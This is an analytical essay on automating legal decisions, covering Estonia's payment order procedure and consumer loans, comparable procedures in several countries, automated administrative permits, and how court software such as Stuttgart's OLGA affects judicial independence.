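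4. **Objection or silence.** The customer has 15 days to respond, or 30 if the proposal reached her abroad. She can object without giving reasons. An objection sends the case to ordinary proceedings, unless the company asked at the start to drop it in that event.
5. **Order.** If she neither pays nor objects, the court orders her to pay €480, plus the court fee and €20 towards the company's costs. The company can enforce the order immediately, even before she receives it.

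She then has 15 days to appeal, but only on narrow grounds. She can show that the proposal did not reach her in time through no fault of her own, or that some other good reason prevented her from objecting. She can also argue that the case never met the conditions for the procedure or that the claim is evidently unfounded.

Section 489² of the code lets the information system issue the proposal, the payment order and any other order in the procedure, which would include a refusal. The system can easily compare €60 with €420 or count 15 days. It can't find out whether the customer's phone worked, but the code doesn't require anyone to check, because the company's own confirmation is enough.

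The procedure suited automation because its drafters had already removed the legal assessment. Vutt, in an analysis for the Supreme Court, explains that an early draft required courts to refuse an "unpersuasive" application, one that would fail even if the creditor proved every fact in it. An official applying that test would have had to notice, for example, that a contract was void. The drafters dropped the test before the procedure began in 2006. The remaining work was mostly lookup and arithmetic, like the easy parts of the air passenger claim.

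Latvia now wants system-generated payment orders too. In a letter titled *EOPP and the Estonian Code of Civil Procedure* (Rieksta-Liepiņa, 2025), the Latvian justice ministry asked Estonia whether its system had ever generated an erroneous order, and whether people appealed against one in the usual way. The ministry remarked that the Estonian code seemed to contain only two provisions on the subject.

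### Why the courts stopped using it for consumer loans

A payday lender and a phone company can fill in the same form, but a claim for an unpaid loan is more likely to include money the borrower doesn't legally owe. In March 2014 Estonia's Supreme Court warned parliament that people who take out payday loans typically know little about the law, so many who deserved protection would not get it, especially in payment order cases (quoted in Tarvis and Volens, *Tarbijakrediidi aktuaalsed probleemid*, 2025). The provision on automated orders took effect less than three months after the warning.

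EU law was already moving in the opposite direction. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (C-618/10, 2012), a Spanish bank had lent a man €30,000 for a car, at about 8% interest and 29% on late payments. When he fell behind, the bank applied for a payment order. The borrower had not objected, but the judge thought 29% unfair and cut it to 19%. The Court of Justice of the EU held that a national court must be able to examine such a term without being asked, if it has the necessary facts and law before it. It also held that the national court must disregard an unfair term entirely rather than lower the rate, since otherwise a lender would risk little by trying an excessive one.

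This was awkward for Estonia, where the court doesn't receive the contract. *Euroopa Liidu liikmesriikide maksekäsumenetluse regulatsiooni ning Euroopa Kohtu praktika analüüs* (Kalamees, Sein and Saare, 2025), a study of payment orders in EU law, reports that Estonian lawyers asked as early as 2012 whether the judgment meant the end of the procedure. Parliament's main response, which took effect in 2018, was to exclude consumer loans that cost more than the statutory maximum and contracts whose late-payment rate was more than three times the statutory one. A program can check both limits, but a contract that meets them may still contain an unfair clause, which the program can't check without receiving the contract.

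As Kalamees and colleagues note, the Court of Justice also held in *DSK Bank* that a heavy workload does not release a court from examining contract terms for unfairness. In another of these cases, involving the Estonian lender Bondora, it decided in 2019 that a judge handling a cross-border European payment order may ask the creditor for the contract.

In November 2023 Estonia's Supreme Court went further and held that a lender must prove it lent responsibly, even in payment order proceedings. Responsible lending includes checking that the borrower could afford the loan. Courts must examine this whether or not the borrower raises it. The Court of Justice had not yet decided whether EU law requires such an examination in payment order cases.

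Chief Justice Villu Kõve argued before two committees of Estonia's parliament that issuing a payment order is adjudication, but that the court officials who issue these orders may not adjudicate on the substance of a case (minutes in Riigikogu, 2026). He said officials therefore exceed their powers if they examine the loan, and break the rule the Supreme Court laid down if they don't.

The courts responded by setting consumer credit claims aside. Kai Härmand, who heads the civil division of Harju District Court, told ERR News that nobody can compare the alleged facts with evidence in a payment order case. She added that continuing as before would mean "we're just creating more debtors" (*Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*).

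Luha's *Procedural statistics for district, administrative and circuit courts in 2025* counts 31,120 new payment order matters that year, roughly 16,000 (34.3%) fewer than in 2024. Other non-criminal cases rose by only about 2,300, to 37,538, so most of the missing claims did not become ordinary lawsuits within the year. Lenders may have waited for the reform, settled or given up, but the figures cover every kind of payment order claim and can't show which.

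### A reform that avoids the question

The bill that the committees discussed in May 2026 kept consumer loans in the procedure but reduced what lenders could claim there to the principal and interest at the statutory rate. Lenders would have to sue in the ordinary way for contractual interest and fees. Kõve called this a compromise, and he saw the complete exclusion of consumer credit as the alternative.

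The compromise is clever because the court no longer has to find out which lenders broke the rules on responsible lending. A lender that broke them would have to recalculate its claim at the statutory rate anyway. If every lender gets only that amount, a program can again handle the claims.

Katri Tomson of FinanceEstonia, an industry association, told the committees that honest lenders would have to accept the consequences of a violation they had not committed or bring two cases over the same loan. Her colleague Martin Länts warned that borrowers would pay more if they lost in ordinary proceedings. Tomson's point about double proceedings is sound, although both speakers represent an industry that profits from quick orders. One debt collector estimated that the changes would affect 25,000 to 30,000 claims a year. Parliament passed the act in June 2026 by 56 votes to 8, according to its record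 of the sitting.

The government also wants software to examine the loans. *Towards fully digital courts with AI*, a presentation by Lauri, an adviser at the justice ministry, lists responsible lending among the things AI should check before a submission reaches a judge. This would be almost the opposite of the "robot judge" in *Wired*, because AI would add scrutiny to a procedure that has none.

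Siim Juks, of another lenders' association, objected that AI was not mature enough to decide whether a loan was responsible and that Estonian judges themselves reached wildly different results. The second point is stronger, because a program needs an agreed standard, and a borrower's income, debts and rent do not supply one. Jüri Puust, of the banking association, objected to letting a minister set the criteria, since rules of court procedure need a majority in parliament. His objection applies to any automated procedure in which the settings determine who wins.

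A cheaper safeguard targets large corporate creditors, which file in bulk through a direct data connection. In *Justiitsministri 5. augusti 2015. a määruse nr 26 muutmine* (2025), the Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs gave itself the right to cut a company off from this connection for three years if it submits false or incomplete data. Losing access would hurt a lender with thousands of claims much more than losing a single case, but someone first has to discover that the data were false.

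### Germany, Switzerland and France

Estonia modelled much of its private law and procedure on Germany's. Section 689 of the German code of civil procedure permits machine processing of payment orders, and under it courts should deal with an application by the next working day. Stuttgart began automating the procedure in 1982. The creditor picks the type of claim from a catalogue, and a program checks the form for gaps and implausible entries. Irregular applications go to the *Rechtspfleger*, the court officers whom Article 92 of the Basic Law does not cover.

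Germany also removed the legal assessment before it introduced the computers. Until 1977, the court checked whether the alleged facts would justify the claim. Now the order must inform the debtor that the court has not examined whether the creditor is owed the money. The amount claimed has no upper limit. Consumer loans are excluded if their annual rate was more than 12 percentage points above the central bank's base rate when the parties signed. A program can check this ceiling too.

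German debtors get two chances to object and don't have to give reasons either time. They have two weeks after the payment order. If they miss that deadline, the creditor can apply for an enforcement order, which has the effect of a default judgment, and the debtor then has two more weeks to object. This second chance helps people who understand the situation only when a second official letter arrives. Estonia copied the speed of the German procedure but not the second unconditional objection.

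In Switzerland, a local debt enforcement office rather than a court issues the payment order, at the creditor's request and without asking for proof. The debtor has ten days to object and doesn't have to give reasons, and can even object orally to the person who delivers the order. If the debtor objects, the creditor has to obtain a court decision before the office can go any further. Automating the issuing of payment orders would therefore not replace a judge.

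A Swiss order also decides less than a German one. If the debtor stays silent, the creditor can have property seized, but no court has found that the debt exists. Someone who paid a sum they didn't owe can sue to recover it within a year. But anyone can start proceedings over an invented debt, and the entry in the office's register can prevent the supposed debtor from getting a flat or a loan. Since 2019, people have been able to ask the office to hide an entry from third parties if they objected and the creditor did nothing for three months.

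In France, a judge decides whether to issue a payment order. In the *injonction de payer*, the creditor must submit documents that support the claim, and the judge orders payment only of the part that appears justified. The debtor has a month to object, after which a court hears both sides. In 2019 parliament created a single national court to handle these applications digitally, but it abolished the project in 2021 before the court had opened. French procedure comes closest to what *Banco Español* requires, since the judge has the contract and can refuse an unfair charge. But a judge who has heard only one side and has many similar files may review each one only briefly.

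These four countries all have codes, but one gives this task to a machine, another to an administrative office, a third to a judge and the fourth to an official with software. The English and American equivalents fall within the same range.

### Default judgments in England and the United States

English law has no separate payment order. The creditor starts an ordinary claim and, if the defendant doesn't respond in time, asks for a default judgment. For a fixed sum of money, court staff can enter that judgment without a judge. Around nine in ten county court judgments are default judgments. A court must set the judgment aside if staff entered it wrongly, for example before the deadline. Otherwise the defendant has to show a real prospect of defending the claim or some other good reason, and should apply promptly. An unpaid judgment stays for six years on a public register that lenders can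 see.

In American federal courts, Rule 55 requires the clerk to enter a default judgment when the creditor swears to a fixed sum and the defendant has not appeared. State courts, which hear nearly all debt cases, have their own rules. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that, in the places with available data, more than 70% of debt collection lawsuits over the previous decade had ended in default judgments. Many of the plaintiffs were companies that had bought old debts in bulk, often with little paperwork.

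| Place | Who issues the order | What they check first | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Court official or information system | Form, sum and interest ceilings | 15 days |
| Germany | Court computer, with court officers for irregular cases | Form and plausibility | Two weeks, then two more after the enforcement order |
| Switzerland | Debt enforcement office | Form | 10 days |
| France | Judge | The creditor's documents | One month |
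| England and Wales | Court staff, for fixed sums | Deadline and paperwork | 14 days, or 28 if the defendant acknowledges the claim |
| US federal courts | Clerk, for fixed sums | The creditor's sworn statement | 21 days |

Of the countries in the table, only France has a judge review the file. English and American staff enter judgments on unexamined claims much as the German computer does, so the table does not suggest that common law countries are more attached to a human judge than civil law countries. The strictest new rules have come from consumer protection. In 2021 New York's legislature required companies suing over consumer credit to attach the contract or a similar document, and to support a request for default judgment with detailed sworn statements. The result resembles that of *Banco Español*, although no EU directive applies in New York.

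### Convictions on paper and online

England's Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 moves further towards automation by allowing automatic convictions in minor criminal cases. An adult who pleaded guilty online would accept a fixed penalty without a magistrate reading the case. Only offences that carry no prison sentence are eligible, and the government's examples were travelling without a ticket and fishing without a licence. Ministers must make regulations to bring the scheme into force and list the offences, but they appear to have done neither in the Act's first years.

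Unlike a payment order, an automatic conviction cannot result from silence alone. The defendant has to plead guilty and choose the online route. If they do nothing, a magistrate decides the case. The main danger is that people who have a defence they don't know about plead guilty because it is quick. A magistrates' court could later set aside an unjust conviction, but these defendants would first have to learn that it was unjust.

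The existing alternative shows that a human decision-maker may add little. Since 2015, a single magistrate has been able to try minor offences on paper, and many defendants never reply. Train companies used this procedure for a fare evasion offence that the law did not allow them to prosecute this way. In August 2024 the chief magistrate declared such convictions void in a group of test cases, and an estimated 74,000 people were affected. Magistrates had handled those cases one by one without stopping the practice, whereas a program with a list of permitted offences would have rejected them from the start.

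### Agencies and the problem of discretion

Courts automate payment orders by leaving out any question that requires judgment. Agencies can't always do that, because statutes often give them discretion to choose among several lawful decisions. Legislatures and courts have set different limits on automation.

The clearest rule is section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017. An agency may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision allows it and the agency has neither discretion nor any latitude in assessing the facts against the law. Parking permits might qualify if every resident who pays the fee is entitled to one, but not if officials have discretion to refuse.

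Other German statutes are more flexible and allow tax and social security authorities to automate a decision unless there is a reason for an official to deal with the case. Taxpayers can create such a reason by writing an explanation in a free-text field of the tax return.

In Estonia a court set a limit on automated administrative decisions. *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements* (Härmand, 2023) reports that a bill on such decisions had stalled in parliament. Meanwhile the Environmental Board was using an "expert system" to issue forest felling permits. *Requirements for electronic procedures in the recent case law*, a presentation by the Supreme Court judge Pilving, says that it issued tens of thousands of permits a year and could do so within seconds of an application.

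In 2021 the system permitted felling on 8.5 hectares in Pärnu County, more than half of it clear-cutting. The land was in a core area of the "green network", which Estonian planning law protects to preserve ecosystems. According to the Climate Litigation Database, a local association argued in *Päraküla selts MTÜ vs. Environmental Board* that 20 endangered bird species lived there and that the board had given no reasons for its decisions. Two lower courts dismissed its complaints.

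The Supreme Court ruled in September 2023 that the permits were unlawful. The local plan set no specific conditions for protecting this part of the network, which left the board with broad discretion, but nobody had programmed the system to consider the network. Under the resulting rule, as Pilving summarises it, agencies may automate standard discretionary decisions, but a human official must decide complex or atypical cases. ERR News adds in *Estonia's top court* that the board is responsible for the system's decisions and must keep its data accurate, complete and up to date. The court also wanted the public to hear of planned felling beforehand, for instance a week or ten days before a permit takes effect.

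Section 35a would have prevented the problem by banning the automated permit, but it would also have required an official for thousands of routine permits in ordinary forests. The Estonian rule avoids this extra work but requires a reliable way to pick out atypical cases. In *Päraküla* the system failed at this step because it processed protected land like any other. A map of the green network would have been enough to send these applications to an official. Unusual cases that nobody has thought of are harder to pick out because the program has no criterion for them.

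Software can also block a case before anyone has made a decision. Pilving describes a man who tried to renew his weapons permit through an Estonian police portal. The portal would not accept an application without a psychiatrist's certificate, and he was still waiting for an appointment to get one. The Supreme Court excused his late application, because an agency must accept incomplete applications and set a deadline for the missing documents. The majority found nothing unlawful in the portal's design, but according to a dissenting opinion, the portal should have accepted the application and helped him complete it.

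In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that widened the range of administrative decisions an algorithm could make alone. It did so because the law included safeguards. The agency has to disclose that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features on request. The algorithm may not process sensitive data such as health or religion, and an official has to reconsider the decision if the person affected complains.

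The council also limited the use of machine learning. An agency must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it treated their case. An agency therefore may not rely solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without its control and approval. A system that keeps learning from each new case would normally fail this test. A model that stays fixed after training doesn't revise its own rules, but a large language model of this kind might still fail because nobody can explain its individual answers in enough detail.

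The French rule is about explanation, the German one about discretion and the Estonian one about unusual cases. A program that issues felling permits using fixed rules and published code would satisfy the French council even if it granted permits that needed an official's judgment. Common law legislatures can be at least as permissive. The British Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions as long as an official is responsible for operating it.

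### How much does silence prove?

A defendant's failure to object is evidence of a debt only if people who don't owe the money usually object. In a hypothetical example, creditors file 1,000 claims, of which 900 are correct. If 5% of the people who owe the money object, and half of those who don't owe it, then 855 correct and 50 incorrect claims remain unopposed, and about 5.5% of the resulting orders are wrong.

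Now suppose that 400 of the 1,000 claims include unlawful charges, and that only 20% of the borrowers facing them object because the others don't know the law. If the remaining 600 debtors behave as before, 570 correct and 320 incorrect claims go through, and 36% of the orders are wrong. The same procedure performs much worse in this example than in the first because more of the claims are incorrect and fewer people recognise an incorrect one. This is a good reason to treat payday loans differently from phone bills, even if the forms look alike.

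Michigan's experience shows that a person's silence can be very poor evidence against them. From 2013 to 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. The program sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people no longer used, and could treat a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. When the state reviewed about 22,000 findings that the program had made without human involvement, it found that 93% were wrong. The accused had a right to appeal, but many learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refunds.

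MiDAS produced the accusations itself, whereas in Estonia a creditor makes the claim and can be prosecuted for lying. But both procedures depend on the right person receiving a message, understanding it and responding in time. Estonian courts may not notify an individual of a payment proposal by public announcement alone, which prevents the worst failures of notice. They can still deliver the proposal in ways that don't prove the debtor read it, so the code allows a late appeal if the proposal didn't arrive in time.

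The burden of objecting also matters. Kalamees and colleagues explain that the Court of Justice considers whether the rules create a significant risk that consumers will not object. In *Profi Credit Polska* (2018), a Polish defendant had two weeks to object with reasons and had to pay three quarters of the court fee. The Court found that such conditions could deter people from defending themselves. Estonia, Germany and Switzerland do not require reasons. But making it easier to object would not resolve Härmand's concern about payday loans, because a borrower who doesn't know that a charge is unlawful has no reason to object.

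Under EU law, a consumer's failure to challenge a payment order no longer always prevents a court from reviewing the contract later. In *SPV Project 1503* (2022), payment orders against Italian borrowers had become final because the borrowers had not challenged them. The Court of Justice held that the court in charge of enforcement must still be able to examine the contract for unfair terms if no earlier court had visibly done so. A lender with an automatic order may therefore have to defend the contract before a judge when it tries to collect.

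## Judicial independence when software advises the judge

Software raises questions about judicial independence mainly when a judge still makes the decision but first sees a program's summary, calculation or draft. A payment order that no judge reads raises few such questions. A judge may formally ignore the program's output, but whether the judge is free to do so in practice depends on who chose the program, who can see how the judge uses it, and how much work it takes to disagree with it.

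Judicial independence means that ministers and members of parliament may not tell a judge how to decide a case. Court presidents and senior colleagues may not do so either, and appeal judges may correct a judgment only when someone appeals. Parties, journalists, companies and voters may criticise a judgment but may not threaten or reward the judge for it. The Consultative Council of European Judges, an advisory body of the Council of Europe, devoted a section of its 2023 opinion on court technology to the dangers for independence, even though the opinion covers only technology that supports human decisions.

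### How a program can influence a judge without an order

Suppose a justice ministry buys a program that drafts judgments on delayed flights, and its standard text includes a sentence saying that an airline need not keep a spare aircraft. Airlines will win more often if judges leave that sentence in, even though no official has told a judge what to decide. The program may also log who deletes the sentence, and the court president who appraises those judges could ask for the log. Airlines' lawyers could learn which phrases in a brief make the sentence appear.

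Disagreeing with a draft also takes time. If a judge has 600 such claims a year and needs 10 minutes to approve a draft but 40 to rewrite one, rewriting a quarter of the drafts takes an extra 150 × 30 minutes, or 75 hours, which is nearly two working weeks.

In *Grundlagenpapier 2026*, the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts distinguish automation bias from a "default effect", the tendency to keep what is already there even when changing it would take little work. The default effect also influences people who distrust the program, because they start from a finished sentence and every change feels like effort. Judges are probably as susceptible as anyone. In the seven-country experiment on the war crimes appeal, an irrelevant number had more effect than precedent.

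The presidents derive fairly strict limits from Article 97 of the Basic Law, which they read as protecting scheduling, evidence, hearings and drafting as well as the ruling itself. A court administration may not compel judges to use a program that advises on decisions, either directly or through case targets, staffing formulas or appraisals based on the assumption that judges use it. Judges should not face more pressure to justify themselves for not using the program or for departing from its result. The presidents allow administrators and private companies to write such software and select its data, as long as the judiciary keeps effective control.

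### OLGA and the diesel appeals

Several carmakers faced claims that software in their diesel cars cut nitrogen oxide emissions only during official tests. Mercedes and Porsche have their headquarters in Stuttgart, so a large share of the buyers' claims ended up there. By 2023 more than 13,000 diesel appeals were pending at the city's higher regional court, spread over four specialised panels. The grounds of appeal could exceed 180 pages. Most of this was standard text, and the relevant facts were in a different place each time.

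The court developed OLGA (*Oberlandesgerichts-Assistent*) with IBM and the state's justice ministry in about six months. Spoenle (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called ‘Dieselgate’ scandal*, describes how it works:

1. OLGA reads the first judgment, the grounds of appeal and the reply, and recognises sections such as the undisputed facts.
2. It extracts details that the judges have specified, for example the engine type, the emissions standard and whether there was a recall.
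3. It assigns the appeal to a group of similar cases. The judges define these groups from their own case law.
4. The judges filter the list and deal with similar appeals together. A presiding judge can schedule cases with the same engine and the same lawyers for one day.
5. If a panel intends to dismiss an appeal without a hearing, OLGA inserts the price, purchase date and mileage into a template that the panels have adopted.

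OLGA links each detail to its place in the file, so a judge can check it. When the software finds contradictory details, the judge decides which group the case belongs in. Under section 522 of the code of civil procedure, a panel may dismiss an appeal without a hearing only if its members unanimously consider it obviously hopeless, so one judge who distrusts the grouping can prevent the dismissal.

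OLGA got a larger role after the Federal Court of Justice changed the law in June 2023. Following a judgment of the European Court of Justice, it allowed buyers compensation of 5% to 15% of the purchase price even if the manufacturer had not acted intentionally. The courts reduce this compensation if the value of the buyer's use of the car plus its remaining value exceeds what the car was actually worth at purchase.

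In an invented example, a buyer paid €30,000 for a new car and the court sets the loss at 10%, so the car was worth €27,000 when bought. The buyer has driven it 150,000 km, and it would still sell for €12,500. If the court expects such a car to last 250,000 km, the use is worth 30,000 × 150,000 ÷ 250,000 = €18,000. Use and resale value then total €30,500, which exceeds €27,000 by €3,500. This is more than the €3,000 loss, so the buyer receives nothing. If the court expects 300,000 km instead, the use is worth €15,000 and the total is €27,500. Only €500 is then deducted from the loss, and the buyer receives €2,500.

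A single setting therefore decides whether this buyer gets €2,500 or nothing. In Stuttgart the judges set the formulas and designed the system with IBM's specialists in joint workshops. Spoenle attributes the project's success to the mutual understanding this created. If a ministry or IBM had chosen the expected mileage, a judge could have checked every fact in the file and still applied someone else's view of the law. The judges have less control over the remaining value, because the project team planned for OLGA to fetch it from a commercial database. German courts may estimate damages this way, but a company that no court supervises then supplies one of the deciding numbers.

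The panels also agreed on a common order asking parties for missing data and on model decisions for each group. Judicial independence permits this voluntary coordination. But a judge who joins a panel later finds that colleagues have already settled the groups, formulas and templates, and would have to either persuade them to change the system or work around it.

In autumn 2025, fewer than 5,000 of the more than 28,000 diesel appeals filed were still pending. OLGA probably helped reduce the backlog, but how much is unknown. The Federal Court of Justice had by then settled the main legal questions, and new claims declined during 2025. Spoenle gives no figures from a comparable court without the program.

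### FRAUKE and the newer projects

FRAUKE was a program for shorter, more uniform cases, such as air passenger claims. According to a paper of the Landtag NRW, the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, a survey counted 125,000 air passenger cases in German courts in 2023, 80% more than in the previous year. The local court in Cologne, where Lufthansa has its seat, received about 37,300 of them. At the local court in Frankfurt, FRAUKE analysed the parties' briefs, extracted the flight data and suggested text modules for the judgment. The judge decided the claim and chose which modules to use.

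How much such text modules influence a judge depends on what they contain. A paragraph explaining that a delay counts once it reaches three hours only repeats settled law, but one on whether the airline took all reasonable measures contains an evaluation, which a judge in a hurry may adopt along with the wording. A simple precaution would be to have the judge enter the result before the program offers any text.

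FRAUKE became better known than its status justifies. It is listed in the presidents' project list as a demonstrator that IBM and the court completed, while OLGA is in live operation. FRIDA, a less famous Frankfurt program, helps judges with documents in traffic offence cases by finding procedural details in the file with fixed search criteria and combining text modules. Hesse's justice ministry reports good experiences with it, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice.

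Several projects go further:

- MAKI, led by Lower Saxony, structures and summarises files in mass litigation and sets the parties' arguments side by side. Several other states have joined, and the program is still in development and testing.
- The local court in Erding, near Munich airport, is piloting software that extracts data from the claim and produces a draft judgment for certain passenger cases.
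- Baden-Württemberg is developing AKIRA to summarise and structure files, initially for the social courts.
- Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia are adapting a language model for the judiciary, with universities in Munich and Cologne.

Summaries are harder to check than the details OLGA extracts. A judge can compare a purchase date with the contract in seconds, but has to read the file to find out what a summary left out. The presidents therefore prefer rule-based programs where these suffice, and would let language models do preparatory work at most. They want only people to assess evidence, apply legal concepts to the facts and exercise discretion, and they advise caution with pre-written decisions. Drafts like those in Erding come close to that limit, even in simple cases.

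Sentencing is more contentious. Researchers in Cologne and at the Fraunhofer Institute are working on a program that would show criminal judges how other courts have punished comparable offences. It might reduce arbitrary differences between judges, who would not have to follow it. But in their 2022 resolution, the court presidents warned against AI-supported standardisation of sentences. A judge who knows that colleagues usually impose eight months will find it harder to impose four, even for good reasons. Published sentencing statistics could have the same effect, so the objection is strongest if the figure appears automatically in every case.

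### Who chooses the software in Germany

Judges helped design OLGA, but ministries control most of the money. The E-Justice-Rat consists of the top officials of the federal and state justice ministries. In April 2025 it adopted the *Strategie für den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2025), under which the ministries coordinate the development, purchase and use of AI. The officials promise that AI will not replace judges' power to decide and that people will keep the final decision. The justice ministers repeated this promise in their *Gemeinsame Erklärung zum Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2025) and extended it to prosecutors and *Rechtspfleger*. They also announced a shared platform through which all the states can use one another's systems.

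The federal government is contributing money and expertise until December 2026, and a new three-year funding programme is due to follow, according to a government reply to parliament reported in heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*. Central purchasing helps protect judicial independence because a large buyer can insist on inspecting the software and on being able to change supplier, which one small court cannot. The presidents also complain about isolated projects and ask for national standards. But a bad default on a shared platform could affect judges in sixteen states at once, rather than only one court, as it would in Erding.

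Whether a ministry may order judges to use a program depends on the program. An expert opinion for the Land NRW concludes that Article 97 in principle allows rules on using IT systems, such as electronic files, and a duty to attend specific training. In the expert's view, the way the administration imposes these requirements is decisive. The presidents would allow compulsory software only for simple procedures. These positions are compatible because a judge who has to open an electronic file still decides what to make of it, while opening a proposed judgment already means receiving advice.

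### Supervision under section 26

Section 26 of the German Judiciary Act subjects judges to supervision only as far as it does not impair their independence. Supervisors may reproach a judge for conducting official business improperly and urge the judge to work properly and promptly. Judges who consider that a supervisory measure impairs their independence can ask a special service court to review it.

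A dispute that predates language models suggests how Germany's service courts might treat AI. The state of Hesse had the judges' computer network run by a data centre that answered to the finance ministry, and administrators there could technically open judges' documents. In 2011 the Federal Court of Justice accepted this arrangement on condition that the state set binding rules for how the data centre handled judges' documents, and that the justice minister monitor compliance together with judges' representatives. The same reasoning fits the logs of an AI assistant, which may show what a judge asked, which drafts the judge rejected and how long the judge hesitated.

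The other dispute, over speed, began in 2012, when the president of the Higher Regional Court of Karlsruhe reproached a judge for completing only about two thirds as many cases as his colleagues on average. The judge replied that working faster would force him to apply the law differently. The Federal Court of Justice held that supervisors may compare a judge's output with the average but may not demand more than judges can properly handle. The judge eventually lost, and in 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear his complaint.

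An assistant like OLGA would raise the average number of cases judges complete. A judge who refused it and read all 180 pages would fall behind, and a supervisor could criticise the judge's numbers without mentioning the software. German ministries also use the average minutes per type of case to calculate how many judges a court needs. If most judges use a drafting program, that average falls, and the others no longer have time to work without it. The presidents' ban on indirect compulsion covers this, but a judge would find the compulsion hard to prove because nobody has to issue an order that the service court could annul.

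Burchardt (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Justiz und ihre Auswirkungen auf die richterliche Unabhängigkeit*, looks beyond the legal guarantees of judicial independence to how AI affects judges' own behaviour, how others might influence judges through the systems they use, and how the public perceives a court that uses them. Public perception matters because parties can't see how carefully a judge has checked a draft. Customers in a dispute with a carmaker, for example, might doubt the judgment if they learned that the carmaker's software supplier also built the court's assistant, even if the judge had rewritten every line.

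### France: a ministry's database and a court's own tools

The French Ministry of Justice tried to build a decision aid for personal injury cases. A decree of March 2020 authorised DataJust, an algorithm meant to extract the amounts claimed, offered and awarded for each kind of harm from appeal judgments of 2017 to 2019. The ministry wanted to use these figures to develop an indicative compensation scale, inform the parties and give judges a reference. The Conseil d'État upheld the decree in December 2021, but the ministry abandoned the project within weeks, reportedly because the data were too complex and the project required too many resources.

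Critics feared that a scale of averages would turn into a tariff, although French law requires compensation for the whole of each person's loss. But insurers already had large collections of settlements, and many judges already consulted an unofficial table compiled by the judge Benoît Mornet. A public scale could have put injured people on a more equal footing with insurers. A stronger objection is that the government would have designed the reference for damages that public bodies themselves pay, because DataJust also covered the administrative courts, where people sue public hospitals and the state.

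The Cour de cassation prefers to build its own tools. In a report published in April 2025, its working group assessed possible uses by ethical, legal, technical and economic criteria, and recommended relying on the court's own developers where possible. The group considered programs that compare the parties' written arguments, search case law and detect where courts have decided the same question differently. Detecting these differences helps a supreme court unify the law, which is its job, but a ministry that influences judges' careers could use the same program to identify those who deviate. Judges outside the supreme court depend more on the justice ministry, which supplies the assistant Mon Assistant Justice.

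### The ban on profiling French judges

France also protects judges from people who analyse their record. In 2016 a lawyer's website, Supra Legem, used published decisions to show large differences in how often individual administrative judges rejected appeals against deportation. Parliament responded with Article 33 of Law 2019-222, which bans reusing the identity data of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their actual or supposed professional practices. Offenders risk up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

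The Constitutional Council upheld the ban in March 2019, accepting parliament's aim of preventing profiles that parties could use to put pressure on judges or to choose a favourable court. Two further arguments support the ban. French judges often sit in panels and deliberate in secret, so a name under a judgment doesn't show how that judge voted. Small samples also mislead. If two judges each decide 20 appeals and have an even chance of allowing each one, the shares of appeals they allow will differ by 20 percentage points or more about 27% of the time, and a newspaper could easily present the judge with the lower share as harsh.

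The argument from chance weakens with hundreds of cases, so it supports better statistics rather than a criminal offence. Parties also have a legitimate interest in knowing whether their result depends on the judge. If it does, the remedy is training, clearer law or another way of allocating cases, and all of these require measuring the differences between judges first. Zambrano's study of French child custody rulings could examine individual judges' patterns only under strict pseudonyms. The ban also protects judges unevenly, because law firms and insurers that appear in the same court every week know its judges from experience, while a person with one case has no legal way to get comparable information.

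Narrower measures might have been enough. Parliament could have banned the sale of profiles of individual judges while allowing research, or required minimum sample sizes and error margins. Instead, France removed a possible check on judges along with a possible source of outside pressure.

### Switzerland: courts that run themselves

The Swiss Constitution gives the Federal Supreme Court control of its own administration, and the court has long written some of its own software. It developed a program to anonymise judgments with the Bern University of Applied Sciences. Staff check the program's suggestions, so it has little influence on how judges decide. At the Federal Administrative Court, which hears asylum appeals, a program called Bandlimat helps to allocate cases to judges. If judges differ in how they decide, allocation can matter as much as a proposed text. People can override the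 program's allocations. Parliament's oversight committees examined these interventions at the federal courts and reported in 2021.

Cantonal courts have their own arrangements, so the rules on AI for a Swiss judge depend heavily on the court. This protects judges from control by a national ministry but leaves small courts with few specialists to assess a commercial product.

Swiss judges face more pressure from politics than from supervisors. Parliament elects the federal judges for six-year terms, largely in proportion to party strength. In 2020 the Swiss People's Party recommended that parliament not re-elect Yves Donzallaz, a judge from its own ranks, because it disliked some of his judgments, but parliament re-elected him. Switzerland has no equivalent of the French ban on analysing the rulings of named judges, and in 2016 the newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger* compared asylum judges by name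 and party. A party could now use a language model to search all of a judge's published rulings for departures from the party's positions before the next election, which would influence judges even if their own court used no AI.

### English and American guidance for judges

The senior judges of England and Wales published guidance on AI for judges in December 2023 and revised it in April and October 2025. The guidance comes from the judiciary, so no minister is telling judges how to work. Judges are personally responsible for everything issued in their name. They may use AI to summarise text or prepare a presentation, but the guidance advises against relying on it for legal analysis or for legal research they can't verify. They may not enter confidential information into public chatbots. Judges who follow the guidance generally don't have to disclose that they used AI for preparatory work.

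English judges can use Microsoft's Copilot Chat through their official accounts, which prevent what they enter from leaking. But this makes one company's product the convenient choice for the whole judiciary. The Constitutional Reform Act 2005 forbids ministers to seek to influence particular judicial decisions through special access to judges. That rule does not cover a supplier that changes how its model summarises witness statements, though such a change might affect thousands of cases without the supplier intending to influence any of them.

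The Administrative Office of the US Courts circulated a task force's interim guidance on AI to the federal courts in July 2025. The guidance became widely known that October, when a senator asked about two withdrawn rulings. It permits judges and staff to use and test AI but advises against delegating core judicial functions to it, such as deciding cases. Under the guidance, they should check all output, take particular care with novel legal questions and consider whether to disclose their use of AI. It also encourages each court to adopt its own policy.

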